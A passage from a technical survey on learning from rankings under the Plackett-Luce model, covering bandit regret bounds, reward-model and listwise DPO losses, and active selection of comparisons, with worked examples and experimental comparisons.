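To keep its regret low, the learner must play A in most of the first quarter and B in a good part of the second. B's average is then above A's. In the second half of case 1, each play of A loses 1, so the learner can play it only a few times if its regret is to stay low. In case 2, A has become the better arm, but a few plays raise its average only to about 0.13, while B's is at least 0.16. The ranking still has B first, as in case 1, so the learner continues to play B and loses 0.2 per round.

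The temperature can be much higher here than in Theorem 5.3 because the averages stay a fixed distance apart, no matter how long the run is. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens at a constant temperature when utilities change freely and the learner sees rankings of only the shown arms. Neither their algorithm nor their impossibility proof covers this case.

### Games

Low external regret leads to coarse correlated equilibrium, so Liu and colleagues can also apply their algorithms to a platform that recommends actions to several players and receives only each player's ranking of the options. One of their examples is a dating service whose users rank suggested matches.

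In a game, the learners themselves can meet the condition of slow change, without any assumption about an outside environment, because a player's utilities vary only when the other players change their strategies. If every player uses multiplicative weights with learning rate η, each strategy moves by an amount of order η per round, so V is at most of order ηT.

With current-utility rankings, the added error in the equilibrium is of order η^(1/3) if all actions are ranked and η^(1/5) if only the shown actions are. A smaller η reduces these errors but slows learning. With the best choice of η, the most any player could gain by committing to a fixed action falls like T^(−1/4) with rankings of all actions and T^(−1/6) with rankings of the shown actions, up to logarithmic factors. With numerical feedback, it falls like T^(−1/2). The constants grow with the number of possible combinations of actions,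 so the guarantee weakens quickly as players are added.

No learner can guarantee sublinear regret from noiseless average-utility rankings in the adversarial setting, but these rankings may still be enough to reach an equilibrium in a game. If each player ranks all its actions by average utility, the top action is the best reply to the other players' past actions. Always playing the top action is called *fictitious play*. It converges to an equilibrium in certain classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games, but it does not guarantee sublinear regret against an arbitrary opponent.

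### Simulations

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulations with ten actions and 10 million rounds, at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. Regret per round fell in all settings. When the shown actions were ranked by average utility, it fell even with V at T^0.5 or T^0.7, although the theory requires V to be less than T^(1/3). In randomly generated two-player games, average play also moved closer to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

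The result beyond the theoretical limit is weak evidence. The blocks in that test were between 3 and 10 million rounds long, so the learner received new estimates at most three times in a run. The window, block length and exploration rate were also chosen separately for each setting by comparing final results, which a service could not do while serving users. None of the temperatures tested was in the range where the estimator is expected to fail.

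In the simulations with average-utility rankings of all actions, the utilities were a fixed starting value plus independent noise in each round. They changed fast enough to make V proportional to T, but the same action remained best on average throughout. Such sequences are much easier than the arbitrary ones the guarantee covers.

They also simulated routing queries among four language models, Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. A reward model, trained to score answers, stood in for the user, and its scores served as the utilities. The learner received only noisy rankings of the models it had shown, based on their average scores. Its average regret fell over time, so it approached the performance of the best single model.

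The simulation shows that the algorithm can work with the irregular scores of real answers instead of artificial utilities. It can't show that people rank answers according to the Plackett-Luce model, because it generates its rankings from that model. For the same reason, it does not test whether a subscriber remembers and averages past answers correctly, or whether a service could learn the temperature. The prompts came from one fixed dataset, so the simulated user never switched from creative writing to code, the change that motivated the example. A trial with real users would also need ratings or some other numerical measure to tell whether the router had succeeded.

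### A winner and one number

If rankings alone are not enough, a service might also ask for a single number. *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* shows that it matters which number the service asks for. In its model, an arm in a set of m wins with probability equal to its share of the set's total reward. The learner's payoff is that total, and the adversary may change the rewards freely.

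Suppose the learner plays m arms each round and sees which one won and the winner's reward. If m is at least 3 and there are at least 2m arms in total, every learner has linear regret on some sequence. With six arms played three at a time, this regret is at least 0.01 per round.

The proof compares two cases in which arms 1 and 2 swap roles. With six arms, arm 1 has a reward of 1 in 56% of rounds in the better case and 44% in the worse case, and a reward of 0 otherwise. But when the learner plays it with two of the four ordinary arms, arm 1 wins with a reward of 1 in exactly a third of rounds in both cases. In the better case, its rewards often coincide with those of the ordinary arms, so it wins only some of those rounds. In the worse case, they coincide less often. The learner doesn't see the losing arms' rewards, so it can't tell the two cases apart.

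If the learner sees the set's total reward instead of the winner's reward, it can estimate each arm's reward correctly on average by crediting the winner with the total and the other arms with nothing. Suppose three arms earn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 1. The first arm wins 60% of the time, so its average credit is 0.6, which is its true reward. This works for any rewards because an arm's winning probability times the total equals its reward. After correcting for how often each arm appears, the learner can use a method closely related to multiplicative weights.

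Regret against the best fixed set is then at most 2m√(2KT ln(K/m)), and no learner can achieve a better order than m√(KT). The rate would be m^(3/2)√(KT) if the learner saw only the total reward, and √(mKT) if it saw the separate rewards of all m arms. For sets of four arms, adding the winner to the total halves the rate, and seeing all the rewards halves it again.

For a routing service, the total could be a user's overall satisfaction with a page of answers, reported along with their choice of the best one. The estimate relies on winning probabilities being proportional to rewards. Under the usual exponential form of the Plackett-Luce model, crediting the winner with the total would bias the estimates, and the achievable regret is still an open question.

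### Table of external-regret results

The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the point of the result. V is the total change in utilities, and a constant temperature is one that does not shrink as T grows.

| Feedback | Assumptions | External regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arms by average reward when played, no noise | Fixed distributions, fixed gaps | Slightly more than log T, and log T is impossible | Maran and colleagues |
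| All arms by average reward when played, no noise | Fixed distributions with normal noise, any gaps | √T | Maran and colleagues |
| All arms by average reward when played, no noise | Rewards change freely | Linear | Maran and colleagues |
| All arms by current utility | Temperature at most 0.1, utilities change freely | Linear | Liu and colleagues |
| All arms by current utility | Constant temperature, V sublinear | √T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | Liu and colleagues |
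| Shown arms by current utility | Constant temperature, V sublinear | √T + V^(1/5) T^(4/5) | Liu and colleagues |
| All arms by average utility | Constant temperature, utilities change freely | T^(5/6) | Liu and colleagues |
| All arms by average utility | Temperature of order 1/(T log T) or less | At least T/log T | Liu and colleagues |
| Shown arms by average utility | Constant temperature, V of order T^q with q < 1/3 | T^(23/24 + q/8) | Liu and colleagues |
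| Shown arms by average utility | Temperature of order 1/log T or less | Linear | Liu and colleagues |
| Winner of m arms and its reward | Winning probability proportional to reward, rewards change freely | Linear | *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* |
| Winner of m arms and the set's total reward | Winning probability proportional to reward, rewards change freely | m√(KT) | *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* |

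## Training reward models and policies on rankings

The learners in the previous sections choose arms and receive rankings. Language model developers usually collect the rankings first and then fit a model to them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a *reward model* to predict their rankings. The reward model is a neural network that gives each answer y a score r(y). The developer then trains the language model, also called the *policy*, to produce answers that score higher. If people rank according to the Plackett-Luce model, the scores estimate utilities in units of the temperature, up to an additive constant for each prompt.

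### The Plackett-Luce loss

Training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*. For one prompt with K answers y₁, …, y_K, in the person's order from best to worst, the Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability:

L = Σₖ [ ln( exp r(yₖ) + … + exp r(y_K) ) − r(yₖ) ].

Suppose the reward model scores three answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1, and a person ranks them B, A, C. The model gives B a probability of 0.245 of coming first, which adds −ln 0.245 = 1.41 to the loss. It gives A a probability of 0.881 of beating C for second place, which adds 0.13, for a total of 1.53. The order A, B, C, which matches the scores, would have a loss of 0.72.

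At each stage of the ranking, let p(i) be the model's probability that the person picks answer i from those not yet placed. The derivative of that stage's loss with respect to an answer's score is p(i) − 1 for the answer the person picked and p(i) for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore raises the picked answer's score in proportion to 1 − p(i) and lowers each other answer's score in proportion to its own p(i).

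| Change in score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: B from all three | −0.665 | +0.755 | −0.090 |
| Second choice: A from A and C | +0.119 | 0 | −0.119 |
| Total | −0.546 | +0.755 | −0.209 |

These are the score changes for a small step, before multiplying by the learning rate. They add up to zero because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss. A's score changes the most, since the model gave A the highest probability of winning but it lost. In a neural network the scores share parameters, so these numbers weight each answer's contribution to the update.

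### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Many developers instead split a ranking into pairs and use the Bradley-Terry loss, −ln s(r(i) − r(j)), for each pair, where the person placed i above j. The ranking B, A, C gives three pairs with losses of 1.31, 0.31 and 0.13. The changes in score are now −0.612 for A, +1 for B and −0.388 for C. Each change is the answer's number of wins minus its expected number of wins under the model. B won twice, and its expected number of wins was 0.269 + 0.731 = 1.

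If many people rank the same K answers in full and each answer has its own score, the split loss uses only each answer's total number of wins, so the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda score. The Plackett-Luce loss also depends on which answers were left to choose from at each place.

To train InstructGPT, a 2022 language model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI split rankings into pairs. Labellers ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI kept the pairs from each ranking together in training because the reward model overfitted when all the pairs were mixed into one dataset as separate comparisons. Keeping them together also saves computation, since the network scores each of nine answers once instead of computing 72 scores for 36 separate pairs.

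Other developers use fewer pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) notes that many academic studies score several answers with a reward model and keep only the best and the worst. This can distort the estimated utilities even when people follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. The following table shows the utility gap that the Bradley-Terry model would infer for each pair of answers from an unlimited number of rankings, given true utilities of 1, 0 and −1 and a temperature of 1.

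| Pairs used from each ranking | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All pairs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The winner against each other answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neighbours in the ranking | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Top against bottom | 1.81 | 1.19 | 3 |

Two answers tend to be adjacent in a ranking when the person perceived them as similar, so the better one wins less reliably than in an ordinary duel. The better one wins more reliably when the two are at opposite ends, because the person perceived them as far apart. Comparing only the top and bottom answers also widens the gap between A and B more than the gap between B and C, so changing the temperature would not correct the error.

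*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) uses a result by Azari Soufiani and colleagues to describe which ways of splitting a ranking into pairs recover the true utilities. A method that compares an answer with any lower-ranked answer must compare it with all lower-ranked answers and weight these comparisons equally. The weights may differ between positions, so a method can count the winner's comparisons twice and ignore the runner-up's. Using all pairs of a complete ranking satisfies the rule.

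Incomplete rankings are harder to split into pairs. Suppose a person picks A as the best of four answers and D as the worst, but does not order B and C. This reveals the order within five of the six pairs. Only A's three comparisons satisfy the rule, because the order of B and C is unknown. If the developer also includes B's and C's wins over D, the estimates stay wrong however much data there is.

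The exact likelihood avoids this bias by adding the probabilities of all complete rankings that fit what the person revealed, two in this example. If a person reveals only which answer came tenth, there are 9! = 362,880 ways to order the nine above it. Khetan and Oh therefore use pairs that satisfy the rule and choose the weights of the positions to reduce the error. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) describes a compromise that compares groups of answers instead of single ones. Larger groups take more computation but preserve information that pairs leave out.

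### Hunter's algorithm

When the same arms meet repeatedly, a simple algorithm can fit the Bradley-Terry model without a neural network. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it to Zermelo. Let W(i) be the number of duels that arm i won and N(i,j) the number of duels between i and j. Starting from any positive weights, the algorithm repeatedly replaces the weight v(i) of each arm with

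W(i) / Σ [ N(i,j) / (v(i) + v(j)) ],

where the sum runs over the other arms, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three models are compared ten times per pair. A beats B seven times and C nine times, and B beats C seven times, so A has 16 wins, B has 10 and C has 4. Starting from equal weights, the first step gives 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, and the second gives 0.593, 0.299 and 0.108. The weights converge to about 0.657, 0.249 and 0.094. The utility gaps between A and B and between B and C are then both about 0.97 temperature units. At the converged weights, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

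Each step replaces the log-likelihood with a lower bound that equals it at the current weights, then maximises the bound, so the log-likelihood never falls. The bound is easier to maximise because it separates into one term for each arm. Hunter applies the same technique to models of ties, complete rankings and home advantage in sports. A home-advantage term could also represent a preference for the answer shown first.

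The log-likelihood has a unique maximum if, for every way of dividing the arms into two groups, each group has an arm that has beaten an arm in the other. If C had lost all its duels, maximizing the likelihood would push its weight towards zero and its utility down without limit. Human feedback for language models almost never meets this condition for individual answers, because people usually rank the answers to a prompt only once, so the top answer wins every comparison and the bottom one loses every comparison. A reward model can still learn because it scores answers by features that they share with answers to other prompts.

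### Convergence and efficiency

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this case for a reward that is linear in d known features, such as the outputs of a language model's second-to-last layer when only the last layer is still to be trained. They assume that people follow the Plackett-Luce model with a temperature of 1, and compare using the full Plackett-Luce likelihood with splitting each ranking into all its pairs.

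Both methods converge to the true reward on the kind of data used for training. Take the error in the estimated reward gap for each pair of answers in the data, and let E be the root mean square of these errors. With n rankings, the split method satisfies

E ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a small regularisation term that can be zero when the data cover every direction. Four times as many rankings thus halve the bound. The constant C grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, for the same reason that low temperatures made utilities hard to estimate in the previous section.

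The bound for the full likelihood is larger by a factor of about K², but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. With enough data, the full likelihood is the more accurate method. Their formulas for the variance become simple when all answers are equally good and each has its own score. The split method then has a relative efficiency of

3K(K − 1) / ( 4(K + 1)(K − H) ), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

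The table expresses the same result in duels, the unit used earlier for the information in a ranking.

| Answers in the ranking | Value with the full likelihood, in duels | Value after splitting into all pairs, in duels | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 96% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 94% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 92% |
| 9 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 88% |
| 100 | 190 | 147 | 78% |

Splitting loses at most a quarter of the information in this case. With rankings as long as InstructGPT's, a developer would need 6% to 14% more rankings to compensate. Zhu and colleagues also found a smaller error with the full likelihood in simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, three random features and up to 500 rankings. The difference was larger for K = 9.

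The full likelihood's efficiency advantage depends on the Plackett-Luce model being right. If people instead rank by eliminating the worst answer first, the split method can still recover the utilities, but the full likelihood generally does not. The split method's robustness seems worth a loss of around 10% in efficiency.

### Why the highest predicted reward can be a bad choice

A policy can have high regret even when its reward model is accurate on the training data. Zhu and colleagues measure the utility a policy loses per prompt compared with always giving the best answer, which is a stricter standard than the best fixed arm used in external regret. They prove that a *greedy* policy, which always picks the answer with the highest predicted reward, can lose at least 0.1 on average however large n is.

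Their example has four possible answers and two relevant features. The first feature might be an invented quotation, which lowers the reward by 1, and the second a polite tone, which raises it by 0.1.

| Answer | Invented quotation | Polite | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The data contain n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. The many comparisons of A with B give a good estimate of the value of politeness. Only the comparison of B with C gives information about invented quotations, and B wins it by chance with probability 0.27. If B wins, the fitted model gives invented quotations a positive value, and the greedy policy chooses A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D.

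The reward model is nevertheless accurate on n − 1 of the n comparisons in the data. Adding more comparisons between A and B raises its average accuracy but does not correct the policy.

Zhu and colleagues address this with *pessimism*. The learner scores each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any feature weights that are plausible given the data, then picks the policy with the highest score. The value of an invented quotation is very uncertain, so A and B receive a large penalty. D's reward depends only on the value of politeness, which the learner can estimate accurately. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss in this example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Simulations with up to 500 comparisons confirmed the difference between the two policies.

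In general, pessimism works if the data cover the features of the best answers, even if they cover other answers badly. It can't help if the data contain nothing relevant to the best answer. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a given degree of coverage, no method can improve on pessimism's rate by more than a constant factor.

The exact pessimistic policy is hard to compute for a large neural network. Developers commonly penalise the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the language model before this stage of training. Zhu and colleagues consider their result a theoretical reason for such penalties, since the reference model tends to produce answers like those in the data. Their guarantees are weaker for non-linear rewards, where an error term remains even with unlimited data.

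### Direct preference optimization for rankings

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the penalty just described. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model. The policy should maximise

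Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ),

where both sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two models, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every answer, so

r(y) = β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + c,

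where c depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The unknown reward is thus β times the log-ratio of the two models, apart from a constant. The Plackett-Luce loss depends only on differences between answers to one prompt, so the constant disappears. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that it cancels at every stage of the ranking.

Writing h(y) = β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), the listwise form of DPO is therefore

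L = Σₖ [ ln( exp h(yₖ) + … + exp h(y_K) ) − h(yₖ) ].

For two answers, this loss is the ordinary DPO loss, −ln s( h(y₁) − h(y₂) ). If people rank only their k favourites, the loss has only the first k terms. Each term's denominator still includes every answer not ranked in an earlier term, even those that people never rank.

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the better of two answers and halved that of the worse one. Then h is 0.069 for the better answer and −0.069 for the worse one, and the implied chance that the better answer wins is only 0.535. A small β therefore allows the policy to move far from the reference model to fit the comparisons. Comparisons determine utility only relative to the temperature of people's rankings, so the β in this loss is the penalty's strength, measured in units of utility, divided by that temperature.

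When training starts from the reference model, every h is zero, so each remaining answer is equally likely to be picked. The table gives the changes in h for a small step with five answers, again leaving out the learning rate.

| Loss | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, full ranking | +0.80 | +0.55 | +0.22 | −0.28 | −1.28 |
| Plackett-Luce, best two | +0.80 | +0.55 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
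| Plackett-Luce, winner only | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| All ten pairs | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Top against bottom | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The full Plackett-Luce loss lowers the last answer's score more than it raises the first's, because another answer is chosen over the last one at every stage. The two losses for all five places therefore differ even at the start of training.

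Several methods change one part of this recipe. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model. GraphDPO, from *Beyond Pairs* (2026), handles tied ratings by comparing each answer only with strictly worse ones. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies listwise DPO to ranked video captions.

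The same idea extends to behaviour over many steps, such as a robot's movements. *Contrastive preference learning*, a method from 2023, scores each stretch of behaviour by adding up the log-probabilities of its actions under the policy. When a person ranks several stretches, these sums replace the rewards in the Plackett-Luce loss. Zhu and colleagues also point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for learning from demonstrations, treats an expert's behaviour as the winner among all the behaviours possible from the same starting point.

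### Experiments with listwise and pairwise training

Tang and Feng compared the losses on about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each prompt, the language model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments, generated five answers, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked them. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat a fixed set of answers on prompts from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and UltraFeedback's own test set. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and they added GPT-5-mini as a second judge for Arena-Hard.

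Besides the Plackett-Luce loss, they tested a loss based on a *Mallows model*, in which the probability of a choice depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart they are in quality. For a given prompt, the better answer has the same probability of winning any duel, but this probability can differ between prompts. The loss roughly counts the pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order, and gives more weight to prompts on which preferences appear clear.

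| Loss and data per prompt | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, second judge | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, top against bottom | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% | 62.4% |
| DPO, pairs from the best two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | Not reported | 52.0% |
| Plackett-Luce, winner of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, best two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 24.9% | 64.0% |
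| Mallows, top against bottom | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 27.4% | 66.3% |
| Mallows, best two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% | 68.9% |

With only two answers, the Plackett-Luce loss is the DPO loss, so its gains over top-against-bottom DPO must come from the three other answers. The evidence for these gains is weak. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose by about 8 percentage points, but the gain disappeared when the score was adjusted for answer length. The trained model probably wrote longer answers, which language-model judges tend to prefer. On Arena-Hard, the gain was about 3 points with one judge, but the Plackett-Luce models did slightly worse than DPO with the other.

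Most of the Mallows model's gain comes from the loss function. On the same top-against-bottom pairs, replacing the DPO loss with the Mallows loss raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 points. Using the best two of five answers then added 4.3 points. On Arena-Hard with the first judge, the same two changes added 3.9 and 0.7 points. With the second judge, the Mallows model did better with pairs than with longer lists.

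In the second row of the table, the best two of five answers imply seven pairs. Four compare the winner with every other answer, and three compare the runner-up with the answers below it. Splitting the ranking this way satisfies the rule for recovering the true utilities and keeps the same information about the order as the fourth row. Even so, DPO on these pairs had the lowest win rates in the table, 6 points below the Plackett-Luce loss on Arena-Hard and 12 below on UltraFeedback.

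The training procedure is a likelier cause of such a large difference than the statistical efficiency of the two losses, since splitting a complete ranking of five loses only about 8% in efficiency when the utilities are equal. The split gives seven times as many training examples as one pair per prompt, and training took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for the Plackett-Luce loss. The model may have overfitted, as OpenAI's reward model did when it was trained on separate pairs. A fairer test would keep the pairs of each ranking together and match the number of updates.

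Training on more of the ranking did not steadily improve results. With the Mallows loss and five answers, the AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2% for training on the winner alone, 53.0% for the best two, 52.6% for the best three and 51.1% for the full ranking. These rates differ by at most 1.9 points, and the standard error is about 1.7 points. With three answers instead of five, training on the winner alone gave 50.5%, so three answers already provided most of the benefit of a list. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the lower answers is harder to judge and adds noise.

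This need not conflict with the earlier result that most of the information in a long ranking lies below the top. That result concerns estimates of all the utilities, whereas these tests measure only the quality of the policy's own answers. Knowing which of two poor answers is worse may do little to improve a policy that rarely produces either.

Tang and Feng also trained Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but they report results only with the Mallows loss for the best two answers, not with the Plackett-Luce loss. The Mallows loss beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 3.7 points for Gemma and 17.7 for Mistral. On Arena-Hard the differences were 1 point or less. After the adjustment for length, Gemma scored 2.4 points lower than with DPO, and Mistral scored 6.3 points higher.

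Results elsewhere do not clearly favour the full Plackett-Luce likelihood either. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), on learning rewards from images and language, reports Lee, Yi and Oh's finding that splitting rankings into pairs can be faster and work better in practice than using the full likelihood on the same rankings.

A developer who already has rankings therefore has little reason to expect a large improvement from the Plackett-Luce loss alone. But the rankings in Tang and Feng's experiments came from a reward model that always puts the higher-scoring answer first. Human rankings are noisier, and the full likelihood's statistical advantage could matter more there because it comes from averaging out such noise.

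## What longer rankings add when the learner chooses the comparisons

A developer who fits a reward model to existing rankings is limited to the comparisons people happened to make, while a learner that picks the sets itself can request comparisons of arms whose utilities are still uncertain. If utilities are fixed and people follow the Plackett-Luce model, the number of rounds the learner needs is roughly inversely proportional to the number of places people rank in each round. Showing more arms but asking only for the best one barely reduces the number of rounds.

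### Finding a near-best arm

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study a learner that has K arms and shows m different arms in each round. A person ranks the best q of them. With q = 1 the person names only the winner, and with q = m they rank the whole set. The learner's task is to find a near-best arm, which is one that beats the best arm with probability above 1/2 − ε, and it may fail with probability at most δ. In the hardest cases, every learner needs a number of rounds of order

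(K/(qε²)) ln(1/δ).

Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that match this rate up to a logarithmic factor. The rate does not depend on the size of the set, m. For 100 arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 30,000 if people name only the winner, whether from pairs or from sets of 50, and about 6,000 if they rank the best five.

Their simplest algorithm, Trace-the-Best, shows why observing only the winner of a larger set doesn't help. It keeps a champion and shows it together with m − 1 new arms for (2m/ε²) ln(2K/δ) rounds. If the most frequent winner clearly beats the champion, it replaces the champion. In the example, with pairs, each of the 99 challengers takes about 3,300 rounds, for a total of 328,000. Sets of ten test nine challengers at a time, but each set takes about 16,600 rounds because ten similar arms each win only a tenth of the rounds. The 11 sets take 182,000 rounds.

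One choice from ten equally good arms is worth 1.8 duels, as calculated earlier, so the saving is a factor of 1.8. It would stay below 2 for any set. Each further place that people rank adds another choice from the arms that remain, so a ranking of the best five of ten is worth 8.7 duels, 4.8 times as much as the winner alone.

These rates apply to arms that are hard to tell apart. If one arm's utility is five temperature units above that of 99 equal arms, it wins 60% of the rounds in which the learner shows all 100. Ten such rounds would almost certainly reveal it, whereas duels would take at least 50 rounds just to include every arm once.

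The algorithms rely on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. To compare arms a and b, the learner counts only the rounds that included both arms and were won by one of them. The share won by a estimates its probability of beating b in a duel, regardless of which other arms were included, even if the learner chose the sets based on earlier results. For 100 arms, the learner can therefore keep 4,950 pairwise estimates instead of separate estimates for each of the 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

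The same pattern holds for sorting the whole pool. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, allow the learner to misorder two arms only if their model weights are within ε of each other. The rate is (K/(qε²)) ln(K/δ), and larger sets again bring no benefit when people name only winners. One of their methods puts the same reference arm in every set so that it can compare arms that never appear together. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) compares winners with full rankings for a wider class of noise distributions, but leaves open the case where people rank only the best few arms.

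### Regret in model weights

A learner that only has to find a good arm pays nothing for showing bad ones along the way. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, charge for them. If the learner shows the set Sₜ, its *winner-regret* is

R(T) = Σₜ (1/|Sₜ|) Σ [ v(a\*) − v(b) ],

where the inner sum runs over the arms b in Sₜ and a\* is the best arm. The v(b) are the weights of the Plackett-Luce model, so this regret counts neither utilities nor winning probabilities. Rankings determine the weights only up to a common factor, so we can set v(a\*) to 1. An arm whose utility is x temperature units below the best then costs 1 − e^(−x).

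| Utility gap, in temperature units | Loss in model weight | Gap in winning probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.493 |

The loss in weight is always between two and four times the gap in winning probability, so winner-regret and Condorcet regret grow at the same rate. External regret is harder to bound because the loss in weight levels off at 1 while utility can keep falling. With utilities between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 1, external regret is between 1 and 2.3 times winner-regret. These results assume fixed utilities.

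The best possible winner-regret is of order (K/q) ln T, divided by the gap between the best two weights. Suppose 99 of 100 arms have a weight of 0.9, so each loses to the best arm in 53% of duels. Over a million rounds, the lower bound on regret is about 12,300 if people name only the winner and 2,500 if they rank the best five.

Saha and Gopalan's algorithm, MaxMin-UCB, achieves this order with sets of only q + 1 arms. It keeps an optimistic estimate of every pairwise winning probability and builds each set by adding the strongest plausible opponents of the arms already in it. Once its estimates identify one arm as best with enough confidence, it plays that arm alone. The bound has large constants: in the example with q = 5, its leading term exceeds 130,000, although no learner could lose more than 100,000.

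In simulations with pools of 50 arms and sets of up to 40, regret fell as the number of ranked places increased. MaxMin-UCB also had lower regret than two earlier algorithms when sets had up to ten arms and the best five were ranked. The earlier algorithms may show the same arm several times and can't make full use of a ranking, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well each method explores.

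Saha and Gopalan also consider a learner that must show exactly m different arms and sees a full ranking of them. Its regret in a round is the average weight of the m best arms minus the average weight of the arms shown. This measure suits a company that wants to sell its ten best drinks, one of their examples. The best achievable regret is of order ((K − m)/m) ln T, divided by the gap between the m-th and the next best weight. Unlike a learner that settles on one arm, this one continues to receive comparisons after it has found the right set. But those comparisons involve only arms in the set, so the learner still adds regret when it tests the others.

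### When one good arm in the set is enough

Averaging over the set is too harsh if the user simply takes the best option shown. El Mesaoudi-Paul, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model*, therefore charge only for the best arm in the set:

[ v(a\*) − max v(b) ] / v(a\*).

If the best arm has a weight of 1 and the learner shows arms with weights of 0.8 and 0.3, it loses 0.2, whereas winner-regret would be 0.45. The loss is zero in any round where the set contains the best arm, as with weak regret in a duel.

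In this version the best arm depends on the context. Each arm has a list of features in each round, and its utility is a weighted sum of those features with unknown coefficients. The algorithm, CPPL, estimates the coefficients and shows the m arms whose utilities could plausibly be highest. El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues did not prove a regret bound.

In a test on choosing among 20 configurations of a program that solves logic problems, CPPL had lower regret than methods that ignored uncertainty or explored at random. A method that ignored the context had linear regret. In simulations on synthetic data, full rankings gave results very similar to winners alone. This doesn't contradict the results of Saha and Gopalan, because a set can contain the best arm long before the learner knows how the others compare. When the programs run in parallel, observing only the winner also takes less computation,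 because the learner can stop all of them as soon as one finds a solution. To rank them, it would have to let the slow ones finish.

### M-AUPO and the choice of answers to rank

A developer training a language model usually cares about the quality of the final policy, not of the answers shown to annotators during training. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) studies this case. In each round, a prompt arrives at random, the learner chooses up to m answers to it, and an annotator ranks them. The reward is fixed and linear in d known features. After T rounds, the learner outputs a policy. The policy's *suboptimality gap* is how much less reward it earns per prompt, on average, than always giving the best answer.

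Their algorithm, M-AUPO, chooses sets about which it is uncertain. In the version that splits rankings into pairs, it scores a set as follows.

1. For each pair of answers, square the uncertainty about the difference in their rewards.
2. Multiply by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one beats the other. A duel with a predictable result therefore counts for little.
3. Add up the results for all pairs and divide by the number of answers in the set.

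M-AUPO starts with the highest-scoring pair and repeatedly adds the answer that raises the score most. It stops when the set is full or when every possible addition would lower the score. If all pairs are equally uncertain, a set of ten scores nine times as much as a pair, so the rule favours large sets unless the additional answers would give the learner little information.

With sets of a fixed size m, the suboptimality gap is of order

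d/√(mT),

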